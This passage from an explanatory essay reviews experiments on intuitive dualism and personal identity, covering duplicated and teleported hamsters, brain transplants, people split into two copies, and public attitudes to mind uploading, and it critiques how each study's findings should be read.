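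*Reflection increases belief in God through self-questioning among non-believers* describes a similarly mixed record for other ways of changing people's thinking style. Three laboratories had found effects on religious belief, but a large replication of one of the early studies failed. The broadest test is *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, a preregistered experiment with 3,667 people that compared many such techniques. Recalling a time when intuition or reasoning had worked did not have the intended effect. Memory load worked well enough for the researchers to recommend it. Study 2 therefore used the better technique, although its data are weaker.

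No other laboratory appears to have published a direct replication of any of these three experiments. Cruz and Mata (2026), in *Love is in the soul, math is in the brain*, give the general idea some independent support. They asked people to judge, either quickly or slowly, whether various psychological phenomena come from the soul or from the brain. For phenomena with a strong inner feel, such as falling in love, people leaned more towards the soul when they judged quickly than when they judged slowly. Speed made no difference for things like reading a map. This suggests that people do give quick dualist answers, but only about part of mental life. However, the questions mentioned the soul explicitly and did not involve copies.

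Even a reliable effect of intuitive thinking would not show which intuition caused it. A hurried participant may think "that's a different hamster" and so give lower ratings to everything personal. That would widen the gap between body and mind without anyone thinking about non-physical minds.

### Thoughts in a replica and in the afterlife

Iris Berent, a psychologist at Northeastern University, used traits that avoid much of the trouble with "remember". In one task in the first experiment of *How to Tell a Dualist?* (2023), participants imagined a replica of a person's body and judged which of the person's psychological traits would emerge in it. In the other task, participants imagined that the person continues to exist in some capacity after death, and judged the same traits for that case. Some traits were sensations, actions and emotions, such as seeing, walking and anger, which people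 readily connect with eyes, legs and faces. Others were thoughts, such as knowing the difference between good and bad.

Participants considered thoughts less likely than the other traits to emerge in the replica, but more likely to emerge in the afterlife. The strict meaning of "remember" cannot explain the low rating for knowing good from bad, because a replica can know this without having been anywhere in particular. A belief that thoughts are fragile in general cannot explain it either, because participants gave the same thoughts high ratings for the afterlife.

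The design still has weaknesses. People may take "a replica of a person's body" to mean a body with nobody in it, a reading that Forstmann and Burgmer's atom-by-atom description avoids. In the afterlife task, participants are told to assume that someone survives without a living body. Even a convinced physicalist who accepts that assumption will probably say that knowledge survives rather than the ability to walk, because walking needs legs.

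Berent's participants also thought the dead were more likely to keep traits that seem innate, which simple dualism does not predict. For example, they thought the dead were more likely to know the difference between animate and inanimate things than the difference between Paris and London. When participants in a second experiment judged which of the traits are innate, they gave higher ratings to sensations, actions and emotions, the traits they associate with the body. Judgments of innateness correlated with judgments of what would emerge in the replica.

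She explains this as a conflict between two tendencies. Dualism separates the mind from the body, while essentialism leads people to look for a person's innate core, which they locate in the body. Either can override the other. In *How to tell a dualist?*, a Cognitive Science Society summary for general readers, she compares them to wanting coffee that is both tasty and cheap. John and Bill want both, but John goes to an expensive café because he cares more about taste, and Bill goes to a cheap one because he cares more about price. Similarly, a person who imagines hungry ghosts may still be a dualist whose essentialism overrode their dualism in that case.

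This account explains many untidy findings, but it also makes intuitive dualism harder to refute, because any result that doesn't look dualist can be attributed to essentialism. Berent needs an independent way to predict which tendency should be stronger in a given task, and the innateness ratings are a step towards one.

Other results from the same line of research help show that the replica and afterlife answers are linked. *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males* reports that men thought thoughts more likely to appear in a replica than women did, and psychological traits less likely to appear in an afterlife. In an interview, Nautilus' *Why do people believe in ghost stories*, Berent describes a similar pattern in people with autism, who expected thoughts to transfer to the replica but were unsure that they would persist after death. If these groups simply gave higher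 ratings, they would have done so in both tasks. But a group with more convinced physicalists would produce the same pattern, so the finding does not show that the difference lies in intuition rather than considered belief.

The most useful variation asks about a brain scan instead of a copy, so the answers can't depend on a second individual or a copying error. According to *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, people also think that thoughts are less likely than other traits to show up in a brain scan. However, people may just be right about scanners, since someone can believe that every thought is a brain process and still doubt that a hospital scanner could pick out the thought that stealing is bad.

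### The case against inherent dualism

The developmental psychologist Paul Bloom, who worked on the hamster studies, traces dualism to the way the mind develops. He holds that infants have one system for understanding minds and another for understanding physical objects, and that the two are not connected at first. Barlev and Shtulman (2021), in *Minds, bodies, spirits, and gods*, dispute that people are dualists by nature. They argue that people first think of persons as having bodies, and have to learn from their culture to imagine minds without bodies.

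*Religion as a Testing Ground for Cognitive Science* (Shtulman, 2022) reviews the evidence, which comes mainly from religion. Young children are as likely to say that God eats and grows as that God thinks and dreams. Their idea of God becomes more abstract with age, the opposite of what we would expect if they began as dualists. In one comparison, adults in Finland attributed 22% of a list of bodily properties to God, compared with 35% for adults in the United States and 60% for Hindu adults in India. People who believe in reincarnation look for birthmarks and scars to identify who has come back, and trust these more than similarities of personality.

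Cruz and Mata used speed of response as evidence for intuitive dualism, but other response-time results count against it. Christians who say that God is everywhere are slower and less accurate at confirming that God can occupy the space inside a boulder than the space inside a church, where a person could also stand. Time pressure disproportionately increases these errors. When hurried, these people seem to fall back on imagining God with a body. In *The Embodied God*, Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues (2019) interpret such results as evidence that the older idea of an embodied person persists beneath the acquired doctrine and interferes with it.

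The retention gap remains, but it could arise because people think every mind belongs to a particular body. On this view, Jimmy's mind stays in the first chamber with his body. Bert has his own body and so his own mind, and there is no reason for it to contain Jimmy's fears. Participants who reason this way will deny Bert the original's mental states without thinking that any mind could exist apart from a body. If they also believe that fears are brain states, they are mistaken about what physical copying involves, but that mistake is not dualism. Forstmann and Burgmer do not attribute a pure Cartesian dualism to their participants, partly because it mattered to people whether the machine reused the hamster's original molecules.

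There is evidence against Barlev and Shtulman's claim that dualism has to be learned. *Does she still love and feel hungry?* (2023) reports that 10,195 people across 24 countries considered mental states such as love more likely to continue after death than bodily states such as hunger. Religion strengthened the tendency. Shtulman cites groups in Ecuador and Ukraine who say that all of a person's properties end at death, so the pattern may be very common but not universal. The duplication experiments cannot show how much of it is learned. Forstmann and Burgmer expected to find intuitive dualism in every culture, but they focused on the United States and Germany, where, they note, the traditional religions teach that an immaterial soul outlives the body.

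## Whether a teleported person survives

The evidence that people care whether the machine reuses the original molecules comes from Forstmann and Burgmer's teleportation stories, in which one hamster goes in and one comes out.

Because no Jimmy is left in the first chamber, the new hamster is the only one that could have Jimmy's name, sister and memories. Under Nozick's closest-continuer rule, a lone candidate only has to be close enough to the original, but it can still fail that test. Woike and colleagues imagine a ship that burns to ash while a swarm of fish happens to follow its planned route. The fish are the only candidate, but nobody would say they are the ship. Participants could likewise deny that a lone teleported hamster is Jimmy if they thought the procedure had changed too much.

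### One hamster

In Study 4a, the machine destroys Jimmy's body while building the new one, so no original survives to compare with the new hamster. The retention gap is therefore the difference between the new hamster's physical and mental ratings, 0.97 points. Leaving out the original probably has little effect on the gap, because participants in the first duplication study rated Jimmy almost equally on both.

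Twenty of the 80 participants gave the top rating to all twelve facts, so they saw no loss of any kind. This pattern is in line with physicalism, as Forstmann and Burgmer say, but someone who thinks that Jimmy's soul moves into the new body when the old one dies would give the same answers. The other 60 participants were, on average, fairly confident about the body (about 5.9) but only a little above "undecided" about the mind (about 4.6).

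### New atoms and original atoms

In Study 4b, Forstmann and Burgmer gave 150 new participants one of two versions of the story. One was the same as in Study 4a. In the other, the machine separates all the hamster's molecules, sends them through a pipe to the second chamber, and uses the stored scan to put them back together.

| Story | Participants | Physical rating | Mental rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
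| New atoms (4a) | 80 | 6.14 | 5.17 | 0.97 |
| New atoms (4b) | 83 | 6.15 | 5.30 | 0.85 |
| Original atoms (4b) | 67 | 6.47 | 6.10 | 0.37 |

Using the original atoms raised the mental rating by 0.80 points but the physical rating by only 0.32, which cut the gap between them by more than half (p = .033).

Neither physicalism nor belief in a fully detachable soul gives a reason to expect this. Atoms of the same kind are interchangeable, so under physicalism a brain with new atoms in the same arrangement should work the same way and contain the same fears. A soul that can exist without any body does not need to follow its old molecules through a pipe, and could move into the new body just as easily.

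Forstmann and Burgmer conclude that people are "essentialistic dualists", who think of the mind as a non-physical essence present in the matter of a particular body, down to its molecules. On this view, any suitable molecules will make a good body, but the original ones also carry much of the mind. Forstmann and Burgmer leave open whether people imagine this essence spread through the whole animal or concentrated in the head, and suggest testing this by having the machine leave out different parts. They also suspect that the gap would shrink, or even reverse, if a witch teleported the hamster by willpower, because their machine works by purely physical means.

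The ratings support a weaker claim than the label suggests. Participants gave the hamster made of new atoms 5.30 for his mental properties, well above "undecided", so most of them cannot have thought that his mind stayed with the old molecules.

Another, more mundane explanation is that people trust a machine that moves the parts more than one that destroys them and starts again. The slightly higher physical ratings for the reassembled hamster (p = .058) are weak evidence for this. Forstmann and Burgmer therefore looked only at the participants who gave the body the highest rating, about half of the sample. Among them, the mental rating was 6.87 with the original atoms and 6.10 with new ones (p = .004). This difference is about as large as in the whole sample, so doubts about the body do not explain it. However, the comparison is imperfect because participants were selected by answers they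 gave after reading different stories.

The same analysis largely explains the 0.37-point gap found even with the original atoms. Forstmann and Burgmer take this gap as a sign that some of the mental essence gets lost on the way. But participants who thought the body had come through perfectly took only 0.13 points off the mind. Most of the gap must come from people who also had doubts about the body, and some of them may have distrusted the machine.

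### An unbroken history

People can prefer the original atoms without believing in a mental essence. When Parfit's gold watch is reassembled, its owner gets the same watch back, though a watch has no mind. Participants may likewise have thought that the hamster made of his old molecules was Jimmy, put back together, and that the one made of new molecules was a replacement. Strictly, only Jimmy is the sister's brother and the hamster the intern was cruel to, however good a replacement's brain is.

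The wording of the two stories encourages this reading. In one, the machine destroys the original hamster while making the new one, whereas in the other it takes Jimmy apart and transports him. The stories therefore differ in more than what happens to his atoms.

Forstmann and Burgmer suggest that history may explain the remaining gap. People may regard continuous existence in space and time as part of what makes someone the same individual, and the teleporter interrupts it. But this happens in both versions, since even Jimmy's original atoms travel through a pipe as loose molecules. The interruption therefore cannot explain why using the original atoms helped. Participants who care about history could still see a difference, because Jimmy's matter can be traced through the pipe from one chamber to the other, whereas the other version sends only information. We cannot tell from Study 4b whether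 the atoms mattered in themselves or because they provided this link with the past.

Woike and colleagues describe an experiment, inspired by the ship of Theseus, that comes closer to separating original matter from an unbroken life. Participants considered a living organism whose parts had been replaced one after another, and a second organism built from the discarded parts. Adults, and children as young as seven, chose the gradually replaced organism as the one that continued the original. If they had thought that an organism's essence stays in its original matter, they should have chosen the other one. The experiment doesn't directly test essentialist dualism, because participants were asked which organism was the original, not which had its memories. But it suggests that people give more weight to an unbroken life than to original matter when they have to choose between them. Participants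 in Study 4b did not have this choice, and may have relied on the atoms because neither hamster had an unbroken life.

A person's life can continue while their consciousness is interrupted. *You Survive Teletransportation* compares a slow teleporter with a spaceship that keeps its passenger in a coma, since both leave the traveler unconscious for the trip. Anyone who thinks the spaceship passenger survives needs a reason other than the break in consciousness to think the teleporter kills people.

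### Operations that erase the mind

In the hamster experiments, Forstmann and Burgmer asked which of Jimmy's properties the hamster had, but not whether Jimmy had survived, which is what most readers of Parfit's story want to know. A woman who loses all her memories in an accident is still alive, and a perfect duplicate could have all her memories without being her. A mental rating of 5.17 is therefore equally compatible with Jimmy arriving with a damaged memory and with him dying and a similar hamster taking his place.

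Researchers who ask about survival have often used stories about operations, many of which go back to a pair of thought experiments that the philosopher Bernard Williams published in 1970. In one, a person's memories and character move to a new body, and Williams expected readers to say that the person moves with them. In the other, a person's psychology disappears but the body remains and faces pain, and he expected readers to say that the person still exists and suffers it. These reactions conflict if the first implies that people cannot survive without their psychology.

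Nichols and Bruno, in *Intuitions about personal identity* (2010), found some support for this prediction. Participants read a brain-transplant story and rated the patient's survival on a scale from 0 to 9. The average was 5.95 when the patient's psychology was preserved and 4.09 when it was not. In a story about erasing a person's mind, participants tended to say that the person would still feel pain. Such results have led some philosophers to suspect that judgments about personal identity result from cognitive bias and are therefore useless as evidence.

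Latham, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, tested whether the judgments really are inconsistent. Each participant imagined being the patient in one of two stories. In the transplant story, doctors move the patient's brain into an identical new body, and the old body is gone. A scan then finds either that the patient's memories, values and beliefs are all intact or that none of them are. In the other story, doctors wipe the patient's brain to prevent an infection, and the versions differ in whether the patient's body continues. About half of the participants also read that a series of painful injections would follow, and said whether they would feel the pain. The researchers counted a "yes" as survival. The other participants answered yes or no to "Do you survive the procedure?"

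There were eight versions, with 733 participants after exclusions. In every version, a statistically significant majority said yes, including when participants had read that nothing of their psychology remained. With about 90 people per version, a significant majority means roughly 60% or more. Psychology still made a difference. In the transplant story without injections, significantly fewer people said yes when the procedure failed, and the published test statistic implies a drop of about 20 to 30 percentage points.

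A second experiment, with another 1,109 people, tested possible explanations. Participants might have assumed that some thread of consciousness connected the patient before and after, so new versions stated that no stream of consciousness did. This had no detectable effect. When the transplant failed in these versions, a majority still said that the patient survived, and the test statistics suggest about two-thirds did. Participants might also have been deferring to the doctors, who had called the procedure the patient's only chance of survival. Replacing the doctors with scientists who did not care whether the patient survived made no detectable difference either.

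Latham and colleagues conclude that people's judgments are consistent, because most people say "survives" throughout. They argue that the best explanation is that people have "a very minimal account of what it takes for a person to survive". People may believe in a bare soul with no features of its own, which can continue when both mind and body change. Or they may have several concepts of survival. The most basic requires very little, the second concerns responsibility and reasons to care about one's own future, and the third, which is closer to bodily continuity, helps us keep track of people in everyday life.

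*Folk concepts of person and identity*, a reply to Nichols and Bruno, also presents evidence that people do not consider psychological continuity necessary for identity. It argues that people can treat an individual as the same one even if it no longer counts as a person. However, it questions whether current experiments can distinguish numerical identity from exact similarity.

### How little survival requires

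The questions that Latham and colleagues asked may have led them to overestimate how readily people think a person survives. "Do you survive the procedure?" can also be read as a medical question, and a patient who is awake and breathing afterwards has survived in that sense, regardless of who that patient now is. "Yes" also always counted as survival, so a general tendency to say yes would produce majorities in all eight versions.

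One part of the second experiment avoids the medical reading. The researchers gave the patient after the operation a separate name, in case participants had lacked a way to think of this patient as someone new. They asked whether the person with that name would wake up or feel the pain, and then asked participants whether they were that person. Of the 392 participants who read these versions, 62.5% said yes.

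The transplant story also preserves more of the person than a minimal account of survival needs, because the brain in the new body is still the patient's own, even when its contents are gone. Someone who thinks that people go wherever their brains go will say "survives" after both the successful and the failed transplant. That view is quite demanding, since it requires a whole organ to be preserved, and a teleporter that uses new atoms preserves none.

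*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports excluding a little over half of the people recruited for each experiment, most of them for failing a comprehension question about the story. Removing them was sensible, but the results describe careful readers and may not hold for everyone else.

Latham and colleagues found no general sign of bias, although they could not explain one result. When a procedure failed, people were more likely to give an answer that counted as survival if the story included painful injections. The researchers accept that this could be a local bias. It could also come from the wording, because the question was about feeling pain in the stories with injections and about surviving in the others. A participant who pictures a patient in pain, and can't think of anyone else whose pain it could be, may answer yes without having decided who the patient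 is.

### A survivor with a damaged mind

The two sets of results are compatible, because a participant can believe both that Jimmy survived the teleporter and that he lost some of his memories. Latham and colleagues suggest that people may recognise better and worse ways of surviving. On this view, someone who keeps little of their old psychology has survived but is, for example, less to blame for what they did before. If people think about hamsters in the same way, the lower mental ratings measure how well participants thought Jimmy survived.

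This would count against one explanation of the retention gap. If survival requires so little, most participants should have accepted the lone hamster as Jimmy even when his atoms were new. The sister would then still be his sister, and participants who denied that he remembers her must have had some other reason, such as a belief in a mental essence or a suspicion that the machine damages brains. But the inference from hospital patients to teleported hamsters is uncertain, because people who think they would survive as an emptied brain may not think they would survive as a new one.

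An experiment could settle this by asking the same participants whether the hamster is Jimmy and which of the twelve facts are true of him. One version would use new atoms and the other the original atoms. If the original atoms no longer raised the mental ratings among people who agreed that the hamster is Jimmy, the atoms probably mattered because participants used them to judge who he was. If the difference remained, essentialist dualism would have much better support.

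## Which of two copies is the original person

When only one hamster comes out of the machine, people can say that he is or isn't Jimmy. They have more possible answers when two beings come out and both seem to remember the original's life. One of these answers, that both are the original, appears to break a rule of logic.

### Why one patient cannot be two people

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about brain surgery. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing one hemisphere of a patient's brain, and the patient lives on with the other. In the thought experiment, surgeons transplant each hemisphere into a different empty head. Two people, Lefty and Righty, wake up in different rooms, each with the patient's mental life. If the patient would have survived as either of them alone, one might conclude that the patient is now both.

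1. A is B, and A is C.
2. If A is B, then B is A, because identity runs in both directions.
3. Identity is also transitive, which means that if x is y and y is z, then x is z. So B, who is A, is also C.
4. But B and C are two people, in two rooms.

The last two steps contradict each other. Counting the people also leads to a contradiction, because if the patient were both Lefty and Righty, there would be only one person throughout, yet there are clearly two after the operation.

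Some philosophers, such as Roderick Chisholm, reply that the patient is one of the two, though we may have no way of knowing which. Lefty and Righty have equally good physical and psychological claims to being the patient, so the answer would have to depend on some further fact, such as where the patient's soul went.

A more common answer is that the patient is neither. On this view, a later person is the original only if nobody else has an equal claim, so the patient dies when the surgeons divide the brain. Oddly, the patient would have survived if they had destroyed one hemisphere. Hardly anyone facing the operation would ask the surgeons to destroy a hemisphere, which is one reason Parfit concluded that numerical identity is not what matters in survival.

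There are two ways to answer "both" without contradiction. David Lewis argued that there were two people all along, who shared a body until the operation, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Alternatively, Lefty and Righty may be one person in two places, in which case step 4 is false. Other philosophers, including Mark Johnston, think there is no fact of the matter, because our concept of a person doesn't determine an answer in cases this strange.

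So a participant who answers "both" contradicts herself only if she also thinks that B and C are different people, and researchers have not always asked about that.

### Derek on Venus and Mars

Many philosophers have assumed that ordinary people would never accept that one person can be in two places at once. Weaver and Turri tested this in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (2018), which reports six experiments with Americans recruited online. In the first, 100 people read about Derek, who lives on Earth in 2450 and feels lonely there. In one version, he tells his teletransporter that he wants to visit his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars. It scans him, and a figure steps out in each woman's apartment and gets a hug. Derek's house on Earth is now empty. In the other version, he visits only his wife, and his mother hugs a person delivering her medication.

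Of those who read about two figures, 70% said that Derek hugged his wife and Derek hugged his mother. In the other version, 86% said that Derek hugged his wife and someone else hugged his mother, so people were not simply choosing the answer that named Derek most often.

Participants might still have been copying the two women, who treat the figures as Derek, or might not have wanted either woman to lose him. So in most of the later stories, Derek wants a shirt from Venus and pants from Mars, and an unnamed man of his height and weight fetches each. The table covers only people who read about two figures.

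| Experiment | Story | Participants | Said Derek did both things | Placed Derek in both locations | Men at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visits to wife and mother | 50 | 70% | 56% | Two |
| 2 | Half of Derek's brain in each of two new bodies | 51 | 73% | 51% | Two |
| 3 | Fetching clothes, or two infants | 101 | 78% | 81% | One |
| 4 | Fetching clothes after a second, an hour or a week | 154 | 80% | 77% | One |
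| 5 | Fetching clothes after a week of weight changes | 100 | 77% | 88% | One |
| 6 | A shorter story with exact clock times | 48 | 70% | 79% | One |

The last column matters more than Weaver and Turri acknowledge. In Experiments 3 to 6, the two men step back into their machines and a single man appears on Earth, with the shirt in one hand and the pants in the other. Parfit had already accepted that one person could have two streams of consciousness if they soon reunited. He imagined separating the halves of his brain during a mathematics exam, trying a different method with each, and then rejoining them to write down the answer. He thought it natural to say that both streams were his, but refused to say the same of two bodies that "could live at opposite ends of the earth."

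Weaver and Turri conclude that ordinary people extend the verdict to prolonged cases with separate bodies, but the longest separation they tested lasted a week and ended in a reunion. Only the first two stories end with two men, and in those barely half of the participants placed Derek in both locations. The question also changed from where Derek is at the end of the story to where he was at any point in it, so the reunion may not explain the whole difference. Weaver and Turri suggest testing separations of decades and figures who develop different beliefs and memories, both of which would be closer to what Parfit had in mind.

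These participants also may not think of identity as intransitive. In Experiment 4, 82% agreed at least somewhat that the same person had retrieved the shirt and the pants, as did 88% in Experiment 6. People who agree with this are treating the two men as one person, which is consistent with transitivity. But they then have to accept some strange facts about Derek. In one version of Experiment 5, he gains five pounds on Venus in the same week that he loses five on Mars, and this detail had no detectable effect on the answers.

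The phrase "same person" may have inflated the agreement, since it can also mean someone of the same character. *One—But Not the Same* connects this ambiguity with research like Weaver and Turri's, and argues that a speaker who uses one pronoun for a man throughout a story is describing him as numerically the same person. This presumably also applies to repeating a name, as in "Derek hugged his wife and Derek hugged his mother". If so, answers that repeat the name are better evidence than the agreement ratings.

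### When the original is still there

De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, doubted that people who answer "both" really think of one person as two individuals. Rips had found that as many as half of participants called both pieces of a split iceberg the original. He and De Freitas suspected that people give this answer mainly when neither candidate has a better claim to be the original, and they ran five experiments to test this.

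In the first, 350 people imagined that scientists had made a perfect copy of them. In some versions of the story, the scientists then killed the original, and the description of the copy also varied. Participants then said whether they considered themselves to be the original, the copy, both or neither. When the original was alive and the scientists merely inspected the copy, 87% chose the original, 13% chose both and nobody chose the copy alone.

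Other versions strengthened the copy's claim to be the original person. When the original was killed, the share of people who chose the copy rose from 15% to 24%. When the scenario described waking up as the copy, the share rose from 6% to 33%. De Freitas and Rips take this as evidence that people think only one of the two can be the original person and choose the stronger candidate, as Nozick's closest-continuer rule would suggest.

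However, the description of waking up strongly hinted at an answer, because it told participants that it felt as if they had "somehow switched bodies". The second experiment, with 262 new participants, tested parts of the description separately. In every version of the story, the scientists killed the original. Participants who were only asked to imagine themselves in the copy's position chose the copy 26% of the time, compared with 11% of those who weren't asked to do so. With the full description, 29% chose the copy and 32% chose both. Imagining the copy's viewpoint therefore had an effect by itself, but the mention of switching bodies may explain many of the "both" answers. Some participants may also have chosen "both" to mean that they used to be the original and were now the copy.

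Competition between candidates cannot be the whole explanation either. In the scenario where the scientists killed the original and nothing was described from the copy's viewpoint, 11% chose the copy and 13% chose both. The other three-quarters chose either the dead original or neither, although the copy no longer had a living rival. They must have thought that a copy was not close enough to be them, or taken the question to be about which body had been theirs.

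In the third experiment, 176 people first read that the original was dead, along with the full description of waking up as the copy. They then read that the scientists had brought the original back to life. The share who chose only the copy fell from 32% to 16%. De Freitas and Rips emphasise that some of these people switched to the original, as they should if only one candidate can be them. But of the 56 or so people who had first chosen the copy, about 13 switched to the original and 23 to "both".

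They also report that reviving the original did not affect how many people chose "both". Their statistical test appears to compare "both" answers with "original" answers, so it would show no effect if the two rose together. The published figures suggest that each rose by about a fifth, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can identify with only one candidate at a time.

### Two equal copies

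In their last two experiments, De Freitas and Rips returned to stories in which the original disappears and two equal copies remain. In Experiment 4, Derek's teletransporter sends one figure to a friend's house and one to a relative's. They asked 138 people who Derek was at the end of the story, and 62% said both.

Another 131 people read that both figures came home that evening, when Derek's wife was getting ready for bed. De Freitas and Rips asked them who could get into bed with her. They expected fewer people to say "both" once the answer had practical consequences. Of the 131 people, 57% said "both".

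De Freitas and Rips report a statistically significant decrease (p = .030), but the raw drop from 62% to 57% is smaller than its standard error of about six points. Their test again compares "both" with another answer, and its result implies that the other answer's share roughly doubled. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that people abandon "both" when they consider its implications. The bedroom question is also a poor substitute for the identity question, because a participant could think that both men are Derek and still think that his wife should not have to sleep with two of them.

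The 62% may be too high because participants who agreed with Nozick that neither man was Derek had no way to say so. They could choose one man, the other, both, or "I am not sure". However, Weaver and Turri did offer a "neither" option and still got 70%.

Experiment 5 tested whether people can imagine what they say they believe. The 208 participants imagined that they had gone to both houses, and rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they were in both places at once. Some answered straight away, and their average rating was 70.5. The others first tried to imagine experiencing both houses simultaneously and chose the picture that best matched what they had managed to imagine. Their average was 78.5.

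| What participants said they had imagined | Share |
|---|---|
| Two consciousnesses, each seeing one house | 26.2% |
| One consciousness watching both scenes side by side | 30.1% |
| One consciousness flipping between the scenes | 24.3% |
| One consciousness seeing the scenes superimposed | 19.4% |

De Freitas and Rips conclude that people's "both" answers do not reflect how they represent persons. People who imagined two consciousnesses agreed somewhat less that they were in both houses (71 on average) than people who imagined only one (80 to 82). If "both" answers came from picturing oneself as two, those who imagined two consciousnesses should have agreed more.

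But people can believe things they cannot picture, as De Freitas and Rips themselves note with the example of a fourth dimension of space. The task may also be hard for reasons unrelated to identity. Anyone who tries to imagine simultaneously what two friends are seeing in different cities will probably flip between them or picture a split screen, even though the friends are different people. De Freitas and Rips would have needed such a comparison to show that the difficulty comes from being a single self in two places.

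De Freitas and Rips found that the popularity of "both" depends on the story. It was the most common answer when two equal copies replaced the original, as Weaver and Turri had found, but few people gave it when the original still existed alongside the copy. De Freitas and Rips suggest that people who say "both" may mean that each copy would be entitled to count as the original if the other did not exist. They also allow that participants may truly believe that they would be both. Their experiments cannot show which reading is correct.

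### Sharing money between continuers

Woike and colleagues gave people two unequal candidates and asked them to divide money. Participants imagined that they were travelling through hyperspace when their travel agency called. Because of an accident, two people, A and B, would come out at the destination, and the traveller would no longer exist in the present state. Each of five things would go to only one of them:

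- body and appearance
- personality and psychology
- memory and knowledge
- friends
- possessions

Whatever a continuer did not inherit came from a randomly chosen person of the same age and gender. Each participant saw one of the 32 ways to distribute five things between two people.

In the first study, 704 Americans divided $100,000 of insurance money before the accident took effect. An equal split was the most common choice, and few people gave everything to one continuer. On average, participants gave more to a continuer who had their memory or psychology. Whether a continuer had their body, friends or possessions made no significant difference. When memory and psychology went to different continuers, more than half of the participants divided the money roughly equally.

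Dividing money doesn't commit anyone to a view about identity, although De Freitas and Rips cite the even splits as apparent violations of transitivity. Parents can leave equal sums to two children without thinking that they are either child. Parfit held that when one person becomes two, neither is the original, but he would still expect a traveller to care about both. Nozick thought that people should care about less close continuers in proportion to their closeness, so even an uneven division may measure concern rather than identity.

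Fairness is another possible motive. Woike and colleagues mention an analysis of 83 studies of a game in which one player decides how to share money with another. Over a quarter of the players who were not students gave away half. To make generosity less relevant, the researchers described the money as compensation for the traveller's own accident. Some participants still wrote that both continuers deserved equal pay, and 87 said they were trying to make up for what a continuer had lost. A person who gives extra money to the continuer without possessions may simply think that continuer needs it more.

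The allocations were somewhat related to identity, because memory and psychology had the largest effects on both the allocations and participants' ratings of how far they would be A or B. But the correlation between how strongly people identified with their preferred continuer and the size of the larger payment was only 0.27.

In their second study, Woike and colleagues therefore replaced the money with an inheritance that could not be divided. A distant relative had left it to the traveller, and 821 new participants had to name A or B as the heir. The table shows how much each inherited feature multiplied the odds that participants would choose a continuer.

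| Feature | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Memory and knowledge | 9.52 |
| Personality and psychology | 3.73 |
| Body and appearance | 1.58 |
| Friends | 1.45 |
| Possessions | 1.18 (not significant) |

The published model implies that participants would split almost evenly between a continuer with only their memory and one with everything else. A continuer with both memory and psychology would be chosen over one with the body, friends and possessions about three times out of four. If one continuer inherited all five features, about one participant in ten would still leave the estate to the other, who had none. Those choices are hard to explain as judgments of identity, and probably come from sympathy or carelessness.

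After both tasks, participants rated several statements about what had happened to them. On average, they leaned towards having survived, but against being the same person as before. They also leaned slightly against being two people, though in the first study some strongly agreed that they were two people and a larger number strongly disagreed. Agreement was higher when memory and psychology had gone to different continuers. So participants were more willing to say they were two people when neither continuer had everything they considered important, which resembles the pattern in De Freitas and Rips's experiments.

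### Another person with the same mind

Two-copy cases separate the question of whether a copy has a mind from the question of whose mind it is. Jimmy is still in the first chamber when participants rate Bert. De Freitas and Rips found that when the original remains like this, most people judge that only the original is them. If people judge hamsters as they judge themselves, this makes it more likely that participants gave Bert low mental ratings partly because they saw him as a different individual.

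De Freitas and Rips's participants could choose only the original without thinking that the copy lacked anything. In the version where 87% made that choice, they read that scientists had confirmed that all the copy's physical and psychological traits were identical to theirs. Some may have doubted this, but nobody asked them whether the copy had their memories or feelings.

The hyperspace story makes the separation clearer because both continuers are complete people, each with a stranger's memory or personality in place of what they did not inherit. Participants tended to identify with only one of them, even though they could expect the other to think, remember and feel as well as anyone does.

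## Whether an uploaded person lives on

People who consider uploading have to decide both whether a copy can be the original and whether a person can continue as software. Researchers have rarely asked the public the second question. Most of their studies ask whether uploading is attractive or morally acceptable, and someone can object to uploading while being quite sure that the person survives it.

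### An hour with two uploads

In spring 2020, Thornton ran an online questionnaire about public attitudes to mind uploading, mainly in the UK (*Mind uploading*, 2021). Just over a quarter of the 82 participants said they would upload, and almost twice as many said they would not. Her early research also showed that people reacted strongly for or against the idea and were reluctant to consider the other side. For the next study, *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (2024), Thornton, Lang and colleagues therefore built a website that tells the stories of two fictional uploads, with questions along the way.

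One of them is Nathan, from the television comedy *Upload*, who dies at 27 after a car accident and lives on as an avatar in a virtual world. The other is Simon, from the computer game *Soma*, who has his brain scanned in 2015 and begins to exist as an upload in 2104. The researchers recruited 128 participants online. They were 41 years old on average and took about 71 minutes to go through the site. Only 31% said beforehand that they were very or extremely aware of mind uploading.

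Participants chose and ranked the three most appealing and the three most worrying features of uploading from two lists. A feature earned three points for each first place, two for each second place and one for each third place.

| Most appealing | Points | Most worrying | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being there for loved ones after death | 165 | Mental abuse or torture | 95 |
| More happiness and well-being | 98 | Life losing its meaning | 71 |
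| No physical pain | 81 | Hacking or lack of privacy | 66 |
| Continuing to learn and develop | 75 | Being just a copy or clone | 66 |

The most popular hope doesn't require the uploaded person to survive. A parent could want their upload to help look after the children, as the replica on Mars would in Parfit's story, and still regard the upload as someone else.

The greatest fear, torture, is more revealing, because someone who ranks it as a drawback of being uploaded is probably imagining that they would be the one in pain, although people can also worry about the torture of a stranger. Being "just a copy" received only about 9% of all the points for worrying features, but participants could choose only three features. When Thornton and colleagues asked separately how concerned they were that the upload would not truly be them, most were noticeably concerned.

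Just over half of participants wanted to be uploaded into a physical body, and many others said it would depend on the body. Few liked the idea of a robot body, and existing as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular choice. These preferences don't show whether participants thought they would survive the upload, since a person may dread life as an avatar because they expect to live it.

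### A new chapter

Most participants would want to survive only as an original, but 28% would also accept surviving as a copy. Just before this question, they had watched a clip in which Simon finds that he is the copy left behind, while another Simon escapes into space. He says that the copies are "not us". No control group skipped the clips, so it is impossible to tell how much he influenced the answers.

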